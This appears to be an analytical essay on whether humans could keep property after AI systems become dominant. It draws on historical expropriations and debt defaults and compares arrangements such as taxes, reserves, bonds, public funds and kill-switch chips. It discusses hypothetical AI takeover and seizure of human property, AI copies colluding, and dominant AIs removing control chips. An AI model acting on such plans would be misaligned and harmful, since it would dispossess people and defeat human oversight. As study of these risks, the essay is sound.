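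Tasmanian Aboriginal people still exist, though no one speaks any of their original languages as a mother tongue. Many descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, a group that Assadi does mention. Others descend from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born on Flinders Island in the 1830s. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census, although Tasmanians argue about who should count.

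Assadi also writes that the British couldn't negotiate because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. Yet the colonial governor sent George Augustus Robinson to talk to the surviving bands, and Robinson persuaded many of them to leave. They seem to have thought they had made a deal. In 1846 a group on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement and had kept their side of it.

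Aboriginal Tasmanians lost all their land, and the state didn't start returning small parts of it until the 1990s. Assadi blames the enormous technology gap and the lack of a shared property system. Labour probably mattered as well. The colony had thousands of convicts, so settlers had little use for Aboriginal workers, and they wanted the land for sheep. In northern Australia, where workers were scarce, cattle stations came to depend on Aboriginal stockmen, many of whom kept living on their ancestral land, though without title to it. AIs that could run cheap copies of themselves would be more like the Tasmanian settlers, because they would have little need for human workers.

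### Losing the job and keeping the income

A Chinese farmer whom Ögedei spared had grain to tax. Humans living off dividends would be more like an aristocracy whose job has disappeared.

The English aristocracy kept little of its land after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Thousands of thegns had held estates that peasants worked, and had served the king in war and local government. William the Conqueror had Norman knights to do this instead. At first he let many English lords buy back their land, but after a series of revolts he gave nearly all of it to his followers. By 1086 the English held only about 5% of the land as lords in their own right. Some former owners stayed on as tenants. Aelfric, in Buckinghamshire, appears in Domesday Book, William's survey of the country. He had owned his land before the conquest and now rented it from a Norman, on terms the clerk described as harsh and wretched.

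Most peasants kept working their fields, except in the north, where William's army burned the crops and many people starved. The new lords needed workers, but they didn't need the old landlords because they could collect the rents themselves. The Normans therefore kept the producers and replaced the rentiers, which is the opposite of what Assadi needs.

Japan's samurai lost much less. They lived on hereditary stipends, which the new national government took over in 1871 and which consumed about a third of its spending. Once the government had a conscript army, it had little need for a warrior class, and in 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds. A samurai with one of the smallest stipends received bonds worth 14 years of income, paying 7% interest, so his yearly income was 14 × 7% = 98% of what it had been. A great lord received bonds worth only five years of income, paying 5%, so he kept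 25% of his yearly income.

Inflation did more damage, because the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880 while the interest payments stayed the same. Many poorer samurai had to sell their bonds. A large group had already rebelled in 1877, and the conscripts had beaten them. The government could have cancelled the samurai's bonds after the rebellion, but it kept paying the interest and finished redeeming the bonds in 1906. It helped that most of the men running the government were former samurai.

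The Indian princes are an even closer parallel to human rentiers. When Britain left in 1947, more than 500 princes signed their states over to India or Pakistan, sometimes under threat of force. In return, India promised its princes annual payments called privy purses. The constitution's original article on the *Privy purse sums of Rulers* made the payments tax-free and charged them to the government's main fund, so parliament didn't have to approve them each year. According to an editorial note on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, the purses were a quarter of the princes' former income. The rulers of the biggest states probably got a smaller fraction, since India capped most purses at a million rupees.

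The Indian constitution's guarantee of payments to the former princes lasted less than 22 years, though it would be hard to write a stronger guarantee for people with no remaining function. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to end the payments with a presidential order that withdrew recognition from the princes. The Supreme Court set the order aside because the government couldn't get around the constitution that way, according to GKToday's *Privy purse in India*. Gandhi then won an election by a landslide, and Parliament deleted the guarantee through *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*. Her government argued that privileges unconnected with any present function had no place in an egalitarian society.

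The princes told the Supreme Court of India that the purses had been the price of surrendering their sovereignty. They had a point, but in 1993 the court upheld the amendment abolishing the purses. This is a clear example of the commitment problem, because once the princes had surrendered their sovereignty, they could not force the government to keep paying. They did keep palaces and other private property, and several went into the hotel business.

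Some of Moctezuma's heirs kept an income for much longer. The Spanish crown gave them pensions in place of lands they claimed. Independent Mexico continued to pay some of these pensions, with interruptions, until the 1930s, centuries after the family had stopped being useful in governing Mexico.

Living on royalties was much more dangerous for the Osage of Oklahoma. When Congress divided their reservation in 1906, the tribe kept joint ownership of the oil and gas beneath it, and in the 1920s the royalties made the Osage some of the richest people in the world. The federal government declared many of them incompetent, and local courts appointed white guardians for them, some of whom stole from them. Other people married into Osage families and murdered their new relatives to inherit their shares. The tribe still owns the minerals, though outsiders have acquired roughly a quarter of the rights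 to the income. The Osage had strong legal protections, but they depended on sheriffs, judges and doctors who often sided with the thieves.

### Two centuries of unpaid debts

Cases like these are easy to pick to suit an argument. The record is much more systematic for investors who lend to foreign governments, rentiers who do no work for the borrower and usually can't force it to pay. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch 2019) covers more than 300 cases since 1815 in which governments replaced debts they weren't paying with new, less valuable ones. Creditors lost 44% on average. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues 2024) extends the record to 327 restructurings in 205 defaults and puts the average loss at around 45%. Governments repudiated the entire debt in only about 3% of defaults.

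Creditors can lose a lot even when the government eventually repays every dollar. In 52% of the restructurings, governments only postponed payment. If a government owes 100 now and pays it in five years without interest, a creditor who could have earned 10% a year elsewhere loses about 38% of the value, which is also the median loss in a single restructuring.

The record gives some support to the idea that takers stop partway, but they often take more later. The average debt crisis took two restructurings to resolve, and some took seven. Creditors tended to lose more when there were more restructurings.

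Bondholders also get paid for the risk. Meyer and colleagues found that foreign government bonds returned 6.8% a year after inflation and losses from defaults, about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds. People who lose part of their land or shares to AIs won't have collected extra interest beforehand.

Governments have a good reason to pay something because they often want to borrow again, but dominant AIs may not need loans from humans. The total repudiations also happened in wars, revolutions and the break-up of empires. An AI takeover would be more like the Bolsheviks' refusal to pay the tsar's debts than an ordinary budget crisis, so the 3% may be the most relevant part of the data.

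### The cases compared

| Owners | What the takers took | What the owners kept | How long it lasted | Why the takers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian princes under Britain | The better farmland, control of defence and up to 28% of revenue | Internal rule over 45% of the area | About 90 years after the mutiny | The princes were useful allies and annexation had become dangerous |
| Moctezuma's heirs | An empire | Tribute from some towns, later pensions | About 400 years | They helped Spain govern at first, and later cost little |
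| Tlaxcala | Tribute and, gradually, some land | Its council and much of its land | About 300 years under Spain | Spain had needed its soldiers |
| Farmers in north China | Taxes, after a devastating war | Their farms | Until the next tax increase, in 1239 | Taxes were worth more than pasture |
| American Indian tribes | 94 to 99% of their land | Reservations, or nothing for 42% of tribes | Since 1934 for most present land | Congress turned against allotment |
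| Tasmanians | All their land | Nothing | No remainder until the 1990s | They didn't stop |
| English thegns | About 95% of the land | A few estates and many tenancies | Varied | William had rewarded his followers |
| Samurai | 2 to 75% of their yearly income, before inflation | Government bonds | 30 years | Former samurai ran the government |
| Indian princes after 1947 | Their states and most of their revenue | Purses and private property | Under 22 years for the guarantee | India had wanted them to join peacefully |
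| Foreign bondholders | About 45% on average | The rest | Often until another restructuring | Governments wanted to borrow again |

### Owners whom nobody needed

Partial takings are clearly common, but most of these owners were useful to the takers. Ögedei wanted taxes, the Normans wanted peasants, and the British wanted princes who would keep order. Some owners could also fight back, which is partly why the early United States paid for land and why the British stopped annexing states after 1857. These cases are good evidence for Olson's theory and for the importance of resistance, but they provide little evidence about owners who do no work and can't resist much.

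Religion seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The British left Hindu, Muslim and Sikh rulers in place, while the Normans dispossessed fellow Christians. Belonging to the same species may have mattered a great deal, but its effect can't be measured from history, because both sides were always human. Isabel Moctezuma married three Spaniards in turn, so some of the property that Spain let her keep went to the grandchildren of Spaniards, which is a reason for generosity that AIs would not have.

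The objections about work and resistance mostly don't apply to four groups: Moctezuma's later heirs, the samurai after their defeat in 1877, the Indian princes after they gave up their states, and the American Indian tribes since 1934. None of them could have stopped the government from taking what they had left by force, and the government didn't depend on their work, though individual samurai made useful officials. All four still kept something for at least two decades.

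In three of the four cases, letting these groups keep something required few resources. The pensions and purses were tiny parts of a national budget, and tribal lands make up a little over 2% of the United States. The samurai bonds came to roughly three times the government's yearly revenue, but the officials who honoured them were from the same class as the bondholders. The record therefore fits Assadi's fear of precedent less well than Christiano's argument that sparing humans would take very little. Americans, for instance, seem to have kept trusting their own land titles throughout the removal of the Indians.

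The owners who survived also belonged to the political community that took their property, or later joined it. The samurai and the princes were citizens, and from 1924 so were all American Indians born in the country. They could go to court, and the princes, at least, won once. But voting was little help to a few hundred princes in a country of more than 500 million people.

Assadi gives some of the worst cases little weight. He told Filan that Jackson's policy and Germany's attempt to conquer Eastern Europe came from bad preferences, since a rational Germany could have borrowed money and bought the land. The usual argument for worrying about AI is about rational agents, so he thinks these examples are not very informative. That's reasonable, but the same standard should apply to the generous cases. Spanish respect for royal blood and Japanese loyalty to fellow samurai were also preferences,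 and an AI that cared only about paperclips would have neither.

The cases historians can describe may also be too encouraging, because peoples who lost everything early enough left few records and nobody to press a claim. Native American tribes' present holdings are probably the best evidence that a group can keep what remains of its property without the power to defend it. Congress ended the allotment of tribal land in 1934, and tribal holdings have grown slightly since. But for a century and a half before that, the United States kept moving the boundaries of tribal land, usually after promising not to.

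## What arrangements could leave humans with some property?

If AIs took only part of human property, they could leave people with shares that are taxed, a territory, a bond, a regular payment, a stake in a public fund, an account that AIs manage for them, or a small protected minimum. The United States left tribes with reservations, for example, and Japan left the samurai with bonds. The form of the property affects who holds the title, who enforces it and who can change the terms later.

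The rentiers in the earlier example own assets worth 100 and live on the 5 a year that AIs earn with them. We can compare the arrangements by how much each would pay these rentiers, although the ranking depends heavily on the terms.

### Keeping the assets and paying a tax

The arrangement closest to present law is a standing tax. Humans keep their shares and land but pay part of the income each year to AIs or to a state that AIs run. Suppose the assets are worth 100 and earn 5 a year. At a tax rate of 40%, the owners pay 2 and keep 3. A buyer who wants a 5% return would then pay only 60 for the assets, so the owners have lost about as much as if the AIs had taken 40% of the assets outright, even though they still hold title to all of them.

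The tax rate on income from property can rise a long way without changing who legally owns the property. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, which favours wide shareholding in the companies that build advanced AI, accepts extra taxes on the very largest incomes but treats rates near 100% as confiscatory. In the example, humans taxed at 95% would own 100 on paper and receive 0.25 a year. They would receive more, 0.5 a year, if they owned only a tenth of the assets but paid no tax.

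What the AIs tax could matter as much as the rate. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey the taxes and payments economists have proposed for a world where AI can do every essential task. They argue that physical capital such as chips and robots would then be the scarce input, so its share of income would rise towards 100%, while the shares going to human work and AI software would fall towards zero. If they are right, humans should want to own chips and robots more than software, but a tax collector would also want to tax chips and robots.

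The survey also warns that a consumption tax may stop working if AIs use a lot of resources for purposes other than human consumption. An AI-run state might favor such a tax because it could take from humans without naming them in the law. If AIs reinvested everything they earned, a 67% tax on all consumption would fall almost entirely on humans, who would spend 3 of their 5 on goods and pay the other 2 in tax.

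### A territory of their own

A reserve gives humans full ownership of a smaller set of assets. Jefferson's plan, as Assadi described it to Filan, would have left each tribe as a semi-independent nation inside the United States. A human reserve might be as small as such an enclave or as large as Earth, with the rest of the solar system open to AIs. If the reserve holds 10% of the assets, and they earn the same return as the rest, humans receive 0.5 a year.

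That is a sixth of what they keep under the 40% tax, but humans in a reserve could run their own land register, courts and police. They would need AIs to respect the border, but not to settle disputes between neighbours. Violations would also be easier to detect. If one AI built a factory inside the border, all the others could see it, whereas a tax increase from 40% to 45% could pass for a normal policy change. "Leave Earth to the humans" therefore seems a better focal point than any percentage.

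The 0.5 figure is based on AIs continuing to run the assets. If humans let AIs into the reserve to run them, the AIs would soon be operating its power stations and perhaps its courts, and the border would protect much less. If humans kept AIs out, people would have to do the work themselves. Some might prefer having jobs again, but they would probably be a lot poorer than the figure implies.

Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which AIs respect human property and both sides build up capital in parallel. The human share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and the two sides may come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. They add in a footnote that this conflict might not happen if the AI economy operated entirely in space. So a reserve covering Earth would be safer than one covering a single country, but AIs would have to start building their space industry on Earth,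 where all the factories are.

Humans could also try to confine the AIs to a reserve. Under "Plan A", a proposal from Kokotajlo and his colleagues, governments restrict AI-run industry to special economic zones, cap the number of robots and chips, and sell tradable permits to build them. The permit money funds a "Citizen's Dividend", which would reach $1 million a person by 2035, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out the plan, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s and the average human's real wealth roughly keeps pace. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that Plan A is not a prediction. It works only while governments can enforce the cap, which gets harder as the AIs inside the zones get stronger.

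### Selling out

In a buy-out, humans exchange their assets for bonds or an annuity. If they receive half the value of assets worth 100, they get bonds worth 50, which pay 2.5 a year at 5% interest. They would need bonds worth 60 to do as well as under the 40% tax. A 20-year annuity worth 50 would pay about 4 a year, because it gradually returns the capital as well as the interest, but humans alive after those 20 years would get nothing from it.

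Humans also can't learn much from the price unless they know the interest rate. Bonds with a face value of 50 that paid only 3% would give them 1.5 a year. Bondholders also wouldn't share in the gains if the assets did better than expected. If AIs doubled the yield from 5 to 10, owners paying the 40% tax would receive 6, while bondholders would still receive 2.5.

As with Jefferson's ploughs, a sale at half value is an expropriation only if humans can't really refuse.

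A bond specifies exactly what the debtor owes and when, so everyone notices a missed payment. Humans also wouldn't have to understand what the AIs were doing with the factories. But once they had sold the factories, they would depend entirely on the buyer's promise, as India's princes did. They could reduce this risk by taking part of the price immediately in things they can use without anyone's permission, such as houses and medicines.

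### Humans as pensioners

Humans could also own little or nothing and live on transfers from AI income. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in this position to American retirees. He estimates that people with six-figure salaries give roughly a fifth of their income to support the old. Very few of them would voluntarily give that much to a 70-year-old stranger, and some of the recipients are millionaires. They pay because becoming an outlaw or emigrating would be worse. Patel thinks AIs might pay for humans in the same way, provided the law let AIs work and didn't tax them at around 99%.

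A small tax on AIs could give humans as much income as they would keep from their own assets. Suppose AIs own everything and total income is 100 a year. A 3% tax would pay humans 3, the same amount they would keep from their own assets under the 40% tax. If total income grew to 1,000, a 0.3% tax would be enough. Patel's rate of one-fifth would pay humans 20 out of the original 100, four times the 5 they earned from their assets before tax.

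But American retirees vote more reliably than the young. They are also the taxpayers' parents, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas AIs will never become human. Patel's argument requires only that AIs find paying less trouble than not paying, even if they don't love humans. Paying is less trouble for an American taxpayer because the state punishes people who don't pay. AIs that ran the state could repeal the tax, which would be easier than evading it.

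In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) give a partial answer. They point out that nearly every rich country supports disabled and destitute people, whose work most employers don't value highly. If one rich citizen cheats on taxes, the others in effect organise against the cheat by paying the taxes that fund the courts, and they keep paying because they would be punished too if they stopped. AIs could sustain a similar arrangement among themselves, and no AI would gain by being the only one to leave it.

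Trammell and Ho also admit that this arrangement is fragile. By the same logic, the owners of the robots could support everyone else through charity alone, if each owner gave because the other owners would refuse to deal with anyone who didn't. As far as they know, nobody proposes relying on that. A shock could upset it, or the owners could renegotiate. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will also reduce society's incentives to care about people.

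Some AIs might give humans money without being taxed. *Consider granting AIs freedom* suggests that AIs aligned with humans could show their alignment by donating their income to humans. Assadi expects that if AIs could earn wages, companies would have to train AIs that wanted to give the companies enough of those wages to cover the cost of training and running the AIs. But that money would reach only the humans who owned shares in the companies.

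It's also doubtful whether a transfer counts as property. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant to the US, paid into Social Security for 19 years but lost his pension when the government deported him for having been a Communist. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that workers have no property right in their future benefits and that Congress may therefore change them. If AIs took all human assets and replaced them with payments on those terms, humans might live very well, but this would still be total expropriation in the sense used here.

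### A share for everyone

A public fund gives humans assets as well as income. Most proposals come from people worried about unequal wealth among humans, because capital, unlike human labour, is spread unevenly. Suppose ten people own the 100, with one owning 91 and the others 1 each. The rich one receives 4.55 a year and each of the others receives 0.05. If a fund owned everything and paid out the whole yield equally, each person would receive 0.5.

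Trammell and Ho rank such proposals by how much control they give people over capital. Philanthropy gives them none. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on the public's behalf, so the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even from companies that move abroad. Alaska's fund pays its residents a dividend, while Norway's helps to finance public services. Universal basic capital goes further by giving the shares to individuals, who vote them and collect the dividends themselves.

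In their survey, Growiec and colleagues find that taxes on capital can produce much the same incomes as universal basic capital. A 100% tax on capital income, shared out equally, would pay everyone exactly what equal ownership would. But under the tax a few people would still hold the capital, and they would have reasons to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. Growiec and colleagues therefore prefer universal basic capital. They add that people shouldn't be able to sell their holdings or accumulate other people's, because otherwise the equality would soon disappear. That rule protects people from their own bad decisions, but it also removes one of the most useful parts of ownership, the right to sell.

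Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital when it could pay cash and let people buy shares. They answer that people might save too little, that widely spread ownership might protect everyone from a few very powerful owners, and that one large fund might manage money more cheaply than millions of small investors. They compare the second point to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects both gun owners and their neighbours.

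Their ranking becomes more useful when AIs are the ones who might take the property. AIs that controlled a government could end a basic income by changing the budget, or take over a sovereign wealth fund by replacing its board. To take universal basic capital, they would have to seize shares from billions of separate people. This might not be hard for them, but it would be an open seizure that every other owner would notice.

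Setting up such a fund could itself involve humans partially expropriating each other. The survey describes a plan by Mark Garman that would require large companies to transfer part of their market value to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. This may be well worth doing, but it would set an awkward precedent shortly before AIs became strong enough to take property from humans.

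### Assets no human can manage

Most people don't understand what their pension fund does with their money. This usually works out because auditors, regulators and rival managers can follow the decisions and have reasons to expose fraud. If AIs made investments that no human could follow, humans might need to have their property held in trust, as children do. A trustee would hold the legal title and make the decisions, and the humans would be entitled to the benefits.

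AI trustees could take a lot without stealing. If assets yield 5% a year, an annual fee of 2% of the assets takes 40% of the income, as much as the 40% tax. A trustee could also sell assets cheaply to its friends, and humans would notice only disappointing returns. The Osage could understand what their guardians were doing, and it still took outsiders to stop some of the theft.

Humans could hire other AIs as auditors, which would help if the auditors gained by catching a dishonest trustee and didn't collude with it. They could also bind the trustee to a simple rule, such as owning one-thousandth of every listed company. Anyone could check whether the trustee followed this rule without knowing what the companies do, but they would find it harder to tell whether the best companies had stopped listing their shares. Trammell and Ho raise the possibility that only large investors will be able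 to buy into private firms, and that managing small fortunes will become a natural monopoly. A single trustee for all humans might then earn the highest returns, but nobody could leave it for a better one.

### A minimum that nobody can take

Many legal systems protect some property from creditors. Texas protects a family's home from most creditors, though not from the mortgage lender or the tax office. Americans can't borrow against their future Social Security, and Trammell and Ho note that a government might put similar limits on borrowing against a basic income, so that people couldn't leave themselves poor later. An exempt minimum under AI would have to be stronger than any of these, protecting property from taxes as well as creditors.

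An exempt minimum would also protect only people who owned something. Suppose the law exempts up to 2 for each of the ten people in the earlier example, and AIs take everything else. The rich person keeps 2 and the other nine keep 1 each, so humans are left with 11, which yields 0.55 a year. If a fund had first divided the 100 equally, each person would keep 2, and humans would be left with 20, which yields 1 a year. An exempt minimum would therefore protect more property if it were combined with universal basic capital.

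A minimum has some of the same appeal as a border, because "nobody takes a person's home" is a clear rule that humans have long followed, if imperfectly. It would also be a small part of all property, so AIs would give up little by respecting it. But AIs might treat the minimum as all that humans were entitled to.

### The seven arrangements compared

The incomes below come from the example of 100 yielding 5 a year. They illustrate how the arrangements work and aren't predictions of what AIs would offer.

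| Arrangement | Who holds title | Who enforces it | Who can change it | What humans receive in a year | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxed private holdings | Individual humans | Courts and registers, probably run by AIs | Whoever sets the tax | 3 at a 40% rate | The rate rises |
| Reserve | Humans inside it | Humans inside, AIs at the border | AIs strong enough to move the border | 0.5 from a tenth of the assets | The border moves, or the land is poor |
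| Buy-out | AIs own the assets, humans own bonds | Courts that can make the buyer pay | The buyer, by defaulting | 2.5 at half value | Default or inflation |
| Transfers | AIs | The tax office | Whoever makes the law | 3 from a 3% tax on total income of 100 | Lawmakers repeal the tax |
| Public fund | The state or each citizen | The state and company law | Lawmakers or the fund's board | 5 if it pays out everything | AIs take over the state or the board |
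| Trust | AI trustees | Courts and auditors able to follow the accounts | The trustee, within the trust's terms | 3 after a 2% fee | Fees and self-dealing |
| Exempt minimum | Individual humans | Courts | Lawmakers | 0.55 to 1 if AIs take the rest | Prices outgrow it |

The AIs appear in nearly every cell of the middle columns. Humans enforce most of their own claims only in the reserve, which pays the least of the first six arrangements.

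### Rich without a say

Honoré's list of the elements of ownership separates the right to manage a thing from the right to its income, and many owners today have only the income. Some people buy non-voting shares, and most index fund investors never vote on anything, but we would still say they own something. So humans could lose control of the companies they hold and still keep some property, though with fewer rights over it.

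Losing control of the law is more serious than losing control of companies. As long as humans govern the country, shareholders without votes can still go to the press or lobby for a new law if a company cheats them. If AIs govern, the right to vote at a company's annual meeting would not stop the government from taking the shares. Trammell and Ho mostly measure control over companies, though they recognise that control has several dimensions and that a democratically run wealth fund might give citizens more influence than scattered individual shares.

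In late 2026 people in AI safety were arguing about a related idea called handover, in which humanity deliberately lets AI direct its future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes people becoming "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer, and finds it alarming that many in San Francisco consider this one of the better outcomes. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to a future in which paternalistic AIs do everything essential while humans enjoy the proceeds. By contrast, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were convinced it was fully aligned.

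It isn't clear how many people agree with Alexander. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and adds that the public strongly dislikes it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks that, apart from not building superintelligent AIs at all, the alternatives people suggest are either worse or too unstable to last.

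These writers care about self-government more than property, and an owner could reasonably care about both. But the dispute affects what counts as keeping some property. Someone whose title to a house is recognised still has property even if AIs govern the world, but someone who only uses the house at the AIs' discretion doesn't. The two arrangements might look identical for decades, and *On visions of a good future for humanity* describes how the difference could show up later, if AI first left humans free to decide whatever mattered less to it and then gradually narrowed that freedom.

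Some people would like to give humans control that doesn't depend on AI courts. Trammell and Ho put capital with kill switches at the far end of their ranking. These would let each citizen shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment, much as workers can go on strike. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be immensely risky.

*Automation and political power* proposes a gentler version, in which every automated machine would contain a security chip that needed regular permission to keep working. Everyone on Earth would hold an equal share of that permission and could withdraw it at any time. The machines would stop if the share still granted fell below a threshold such as 75%.

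If the chips worked, humans would stop being pure rentiers, because production would need their consent. AIs would then have an encompassing interest in keeping people reasonably content. But if the threshold were 75%, AIs would have to satisfy only three-quarters of people and could take everything from the rest without stopping any machines. A bigger problem is that dominant AIs could remove the chips, build new machines without them, or take over the body that counts the permissions.

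### What humans could set up first

Humans could create most of these arrangements while they still make the laws. They can already set up a public fund, write a trust or exempt homes from seizure. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) suggests passing a tax on corporate equity now but having it take effect only if an index of job losses rises far enough. Such a tax could be easier to pass than an immediate one, because companies that don't expect mass unemployment wouldn't expect to pay it.

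Most such plans are national, and a fund that owned American companies for Americans would give most humans nothing. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system and for planning it before wealth is concentrated in a few places. Growiec and colleagues also think many of these policies would need international cooperation, since owners can move capital to countries that don't tax it.

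Even an arrangement set up early would need AIs to go along with it later. Growiec and colleagues say their policy analysis assumes humanity avoids an AI takeover. If AIs did take over, they write, human incomes would depend on the AIs' wishes and could be zero. *On owning galaxies* is even more doubtful, and blames a lack of imagination for the belief that today's shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. Still, an existing fund would give AIs an established boundary to respect, and an AI that wanted to leave humans something wouldn't have to invent a way to do it.

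Reserves and buy-outs are different because the AIs have to agree to them from the start. Humans can declare Earth a reserve today, but this will have little effect until there are AIs outside it that accept it. A buy-out needs a buyer with something like the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Humans could get the best price while they were still hard to defeat, but AIs can't legally buy anything at the moment.

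## Would what humans keep shrink away over time?

An arrangement that leaves humans comfortable at first could leave them with very little thirty years later. AIs might seize more, or human property might dwindle lawfully through taxes, prices, dilution and new laws. The same defences won't work against both. Guarding the border of human land, for example, wouldn't protect its owners from a land tax.

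Further takings wouldn't have to be large to leave humans with little. If humans lost 10% of their property 22 times, with no growth in between, they would have 0.9²² of it left, or about a tenth. But property that grows 3% a year recovers from a 10% loss in under four years. At that growth rate, humans would get about 21% richer each decade if the losses came once a decade, but would slowly get poorer if they came every three years.

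### A promise to stop

Suppose AIs take a tenth of what humans own and promise never to do it again. They will keep the promise as long as breaking it would lose them more than they gained, for example if seizing another 10 units of property would start a conflict in which they lost 12. But if they get stronger and would lose only 6, the promise no longer protects humans. This is the commitment problem, and it can arise even if the AIs were sincere when they made the promise.

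If humans expect their share to shrink, that can also cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose all property is worth 100, and a war would destroy 10 of it. If humans fought now, they would have a 30% chance of winning what was left, so fighting would be worth 0.3 × 90 = 27 to them and 63 to the AIs. Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humans 30 and the AIs 70. But suppose that in ten years humans would have only a 2% chance of winning. The AIs could then cut the human share to 2, and humans would have to accept, because fighting would be worth only 1.8. At a 5% yield, a promise of 30 would therefore give humans about 15 in income over the ten years, plus the 2 they kept at the end. That total of 17 is less than the 27 they could expect from fighting now, so they would do better to fight.

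The AIs lose too, because they would get 70 if humans could believe them but only 63 if humans couldn't. They would therefore gain from finding a way to limit what they can take. Strong rulers have sometimes managed this. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament gained much more control over the English government's money, and the government was soon borrowing far more than before. The self-limiting AI in Thompson's model similarly caps its own share to encourage humans to produce.

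But the English government kept needing new loans, which gave it a reason to keep its word. AIs that had let humans keep some property to avoid a war would need nothing more from those owners once the danger had passed. So a lasting limit on expropriation would have to be hard to undo, and humans would have to secure it while they could still bargain.

### One breach and then others

On AXRP, Filan imagined a 0.5% chance that an AI would rob humans. If 200 AIs each independently had that chance, the probability that at least one would do it is about 63%. Filan didn't specify a time period. If each AI had a 0.5% chance every year, the probability of at least one seizure would pass 99% within five years.

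AIs probably wouldn't decide independently, because many of them would be copies of a few models, with the same training and quirks. Assadi gave Filan an example of such a quirk while making a different point. He suspects that Claude, Anthropic's model, is more hostile to China than is safe, and that a "President Claude" might start a world war for a reason like that. If one copy came to think that robbing humans was justified, the other copies of that model might well agree.

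If all 200 AIs always decided alike, the chance of a seizure would be only 0.5%. That sounds much safer than 63%, but all 200 would then do it together. Suppose the AIs that stay honest can stop up to ten robbers, but no more. Here is how the danger changes:

| How the 200 AIs decide | Chance that any of them starts | How many start | Chance that more than ten start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | Usually one or two | Less than 1 in 100 million |
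| In ten families of 20 copies | 5% | Usually 20 | 5% |
| All alike | 0.5% | 200 | 0.5% |

With these numbers, the worst case is the middle one, where a seizure is both fairly likely and too big to stop. That is a bit worrying because the AI industry now looks roughly like this case, with a handful of developers each running many copies of its own model.

The table leaves out Filan's other worry, that the first robbery makes a second more likely. The first robbery has already reduced trust in property, so a second does less additional damage. AIs that expect humans to lose the rest of their property may also want to take it before others do.

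A chain of robberies would spread like an epidemic. If each robbery leads to an average of 0.5 more, one robbery becomes two in total, on average. If each leads to 0.9 more, the total is ten. At 1 or above, the chain can run through the whole population. With 200 AIs, a small effect on each is enough to reach that point. If one robbery raises the chance of another from 0.5% to 1% for each of the other 199 AIs, it causes about one more robbery on average.

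Assadi doesn't think property rests on any instinct that would keep it from eroding. He told Filan that hunter-gatherers typically share their kills, and that a good hunter who refuses to share faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. If that's right, property is a convention that people learned fairly late. AIs could learn it too, but conventions depend on what everyone expects, so even a small open breach can do disproportionate harm.

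He hopes AIs would police one another, but each would rather leave the job to the others. Suppose a robbery hurts each of the 199 other AIs by 0.5 units, through lost trust, and an AI that stopped it would lose 20. Together they would lose about 100 from the robbery, so stopping it is worthwhile, but no single AI would give up 20 to save itself 0.5. Governments solve this problem by making everyone pay for the police, and AIs could presumably do the same. But the robbers could offer the police a share of what they steal, and a police force of weaker AIs might be unable to stop the strongest one.

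Clear boundaries, such as the border of a human reserve, would help because violations would be easy to recognize. A rule that also protected AI owners, such as a constitutional ban on one-time levies on anyone's property, would help even more, because AIs that owned most of the world would have the most to lose if it were repealed. But a rule against seizures wouldn't stop humans from losing property in other ways.

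### Dilution

Suppose humans start with wealth of 90 that grows 3% a year, and AIs start with 10 that grows 20% a year. The AIs catch up after a little over 14 years. After 30 years, humans have 218 and the AIs have about 2,374, so the human share has fallen from 90% to about 8%. This happens without anyone taking humans' property, and human wealth more than doubles, before adjusting for changes in prices.

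In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people keep plenty of purchasing power but almost all economic activity comes to serve AIs. They worry that prosperity could hide the change, because the usual economic statistics would look excellent.

Some people wouldn't mind their share shrinking if they still had plenty. Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that he would happily accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, even if others owned galaxies. But he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power, which is a good reason for humans to care about their share of wealth as well as the amount they have.

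On the other hand, a small share might be safer than a large one. Mowshowitz thinks that if humans weren't losing their wealth fast enough, AIs might coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property, as has often happened to rich groups with little power. In the example, seizing everything humans own would make the AIs ten times richer at the start. After 30 years it would make them only 9% richer, which they would gain in about six months anyway at 20% annual growth.

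The result depends almost entirely on the gap between 3% and 20%. Unlike the AIs, humans may have no wages to invest, but they could own the same companies, perhaps with AIs choosing their investments. If humans also earned 20% and spent a quarter of it, their wealth would grow 15% a year. After 30 years they would have nearly 6,000 and still own more than 70% of everything. The AIs wouldn't catch up for over 50 years.

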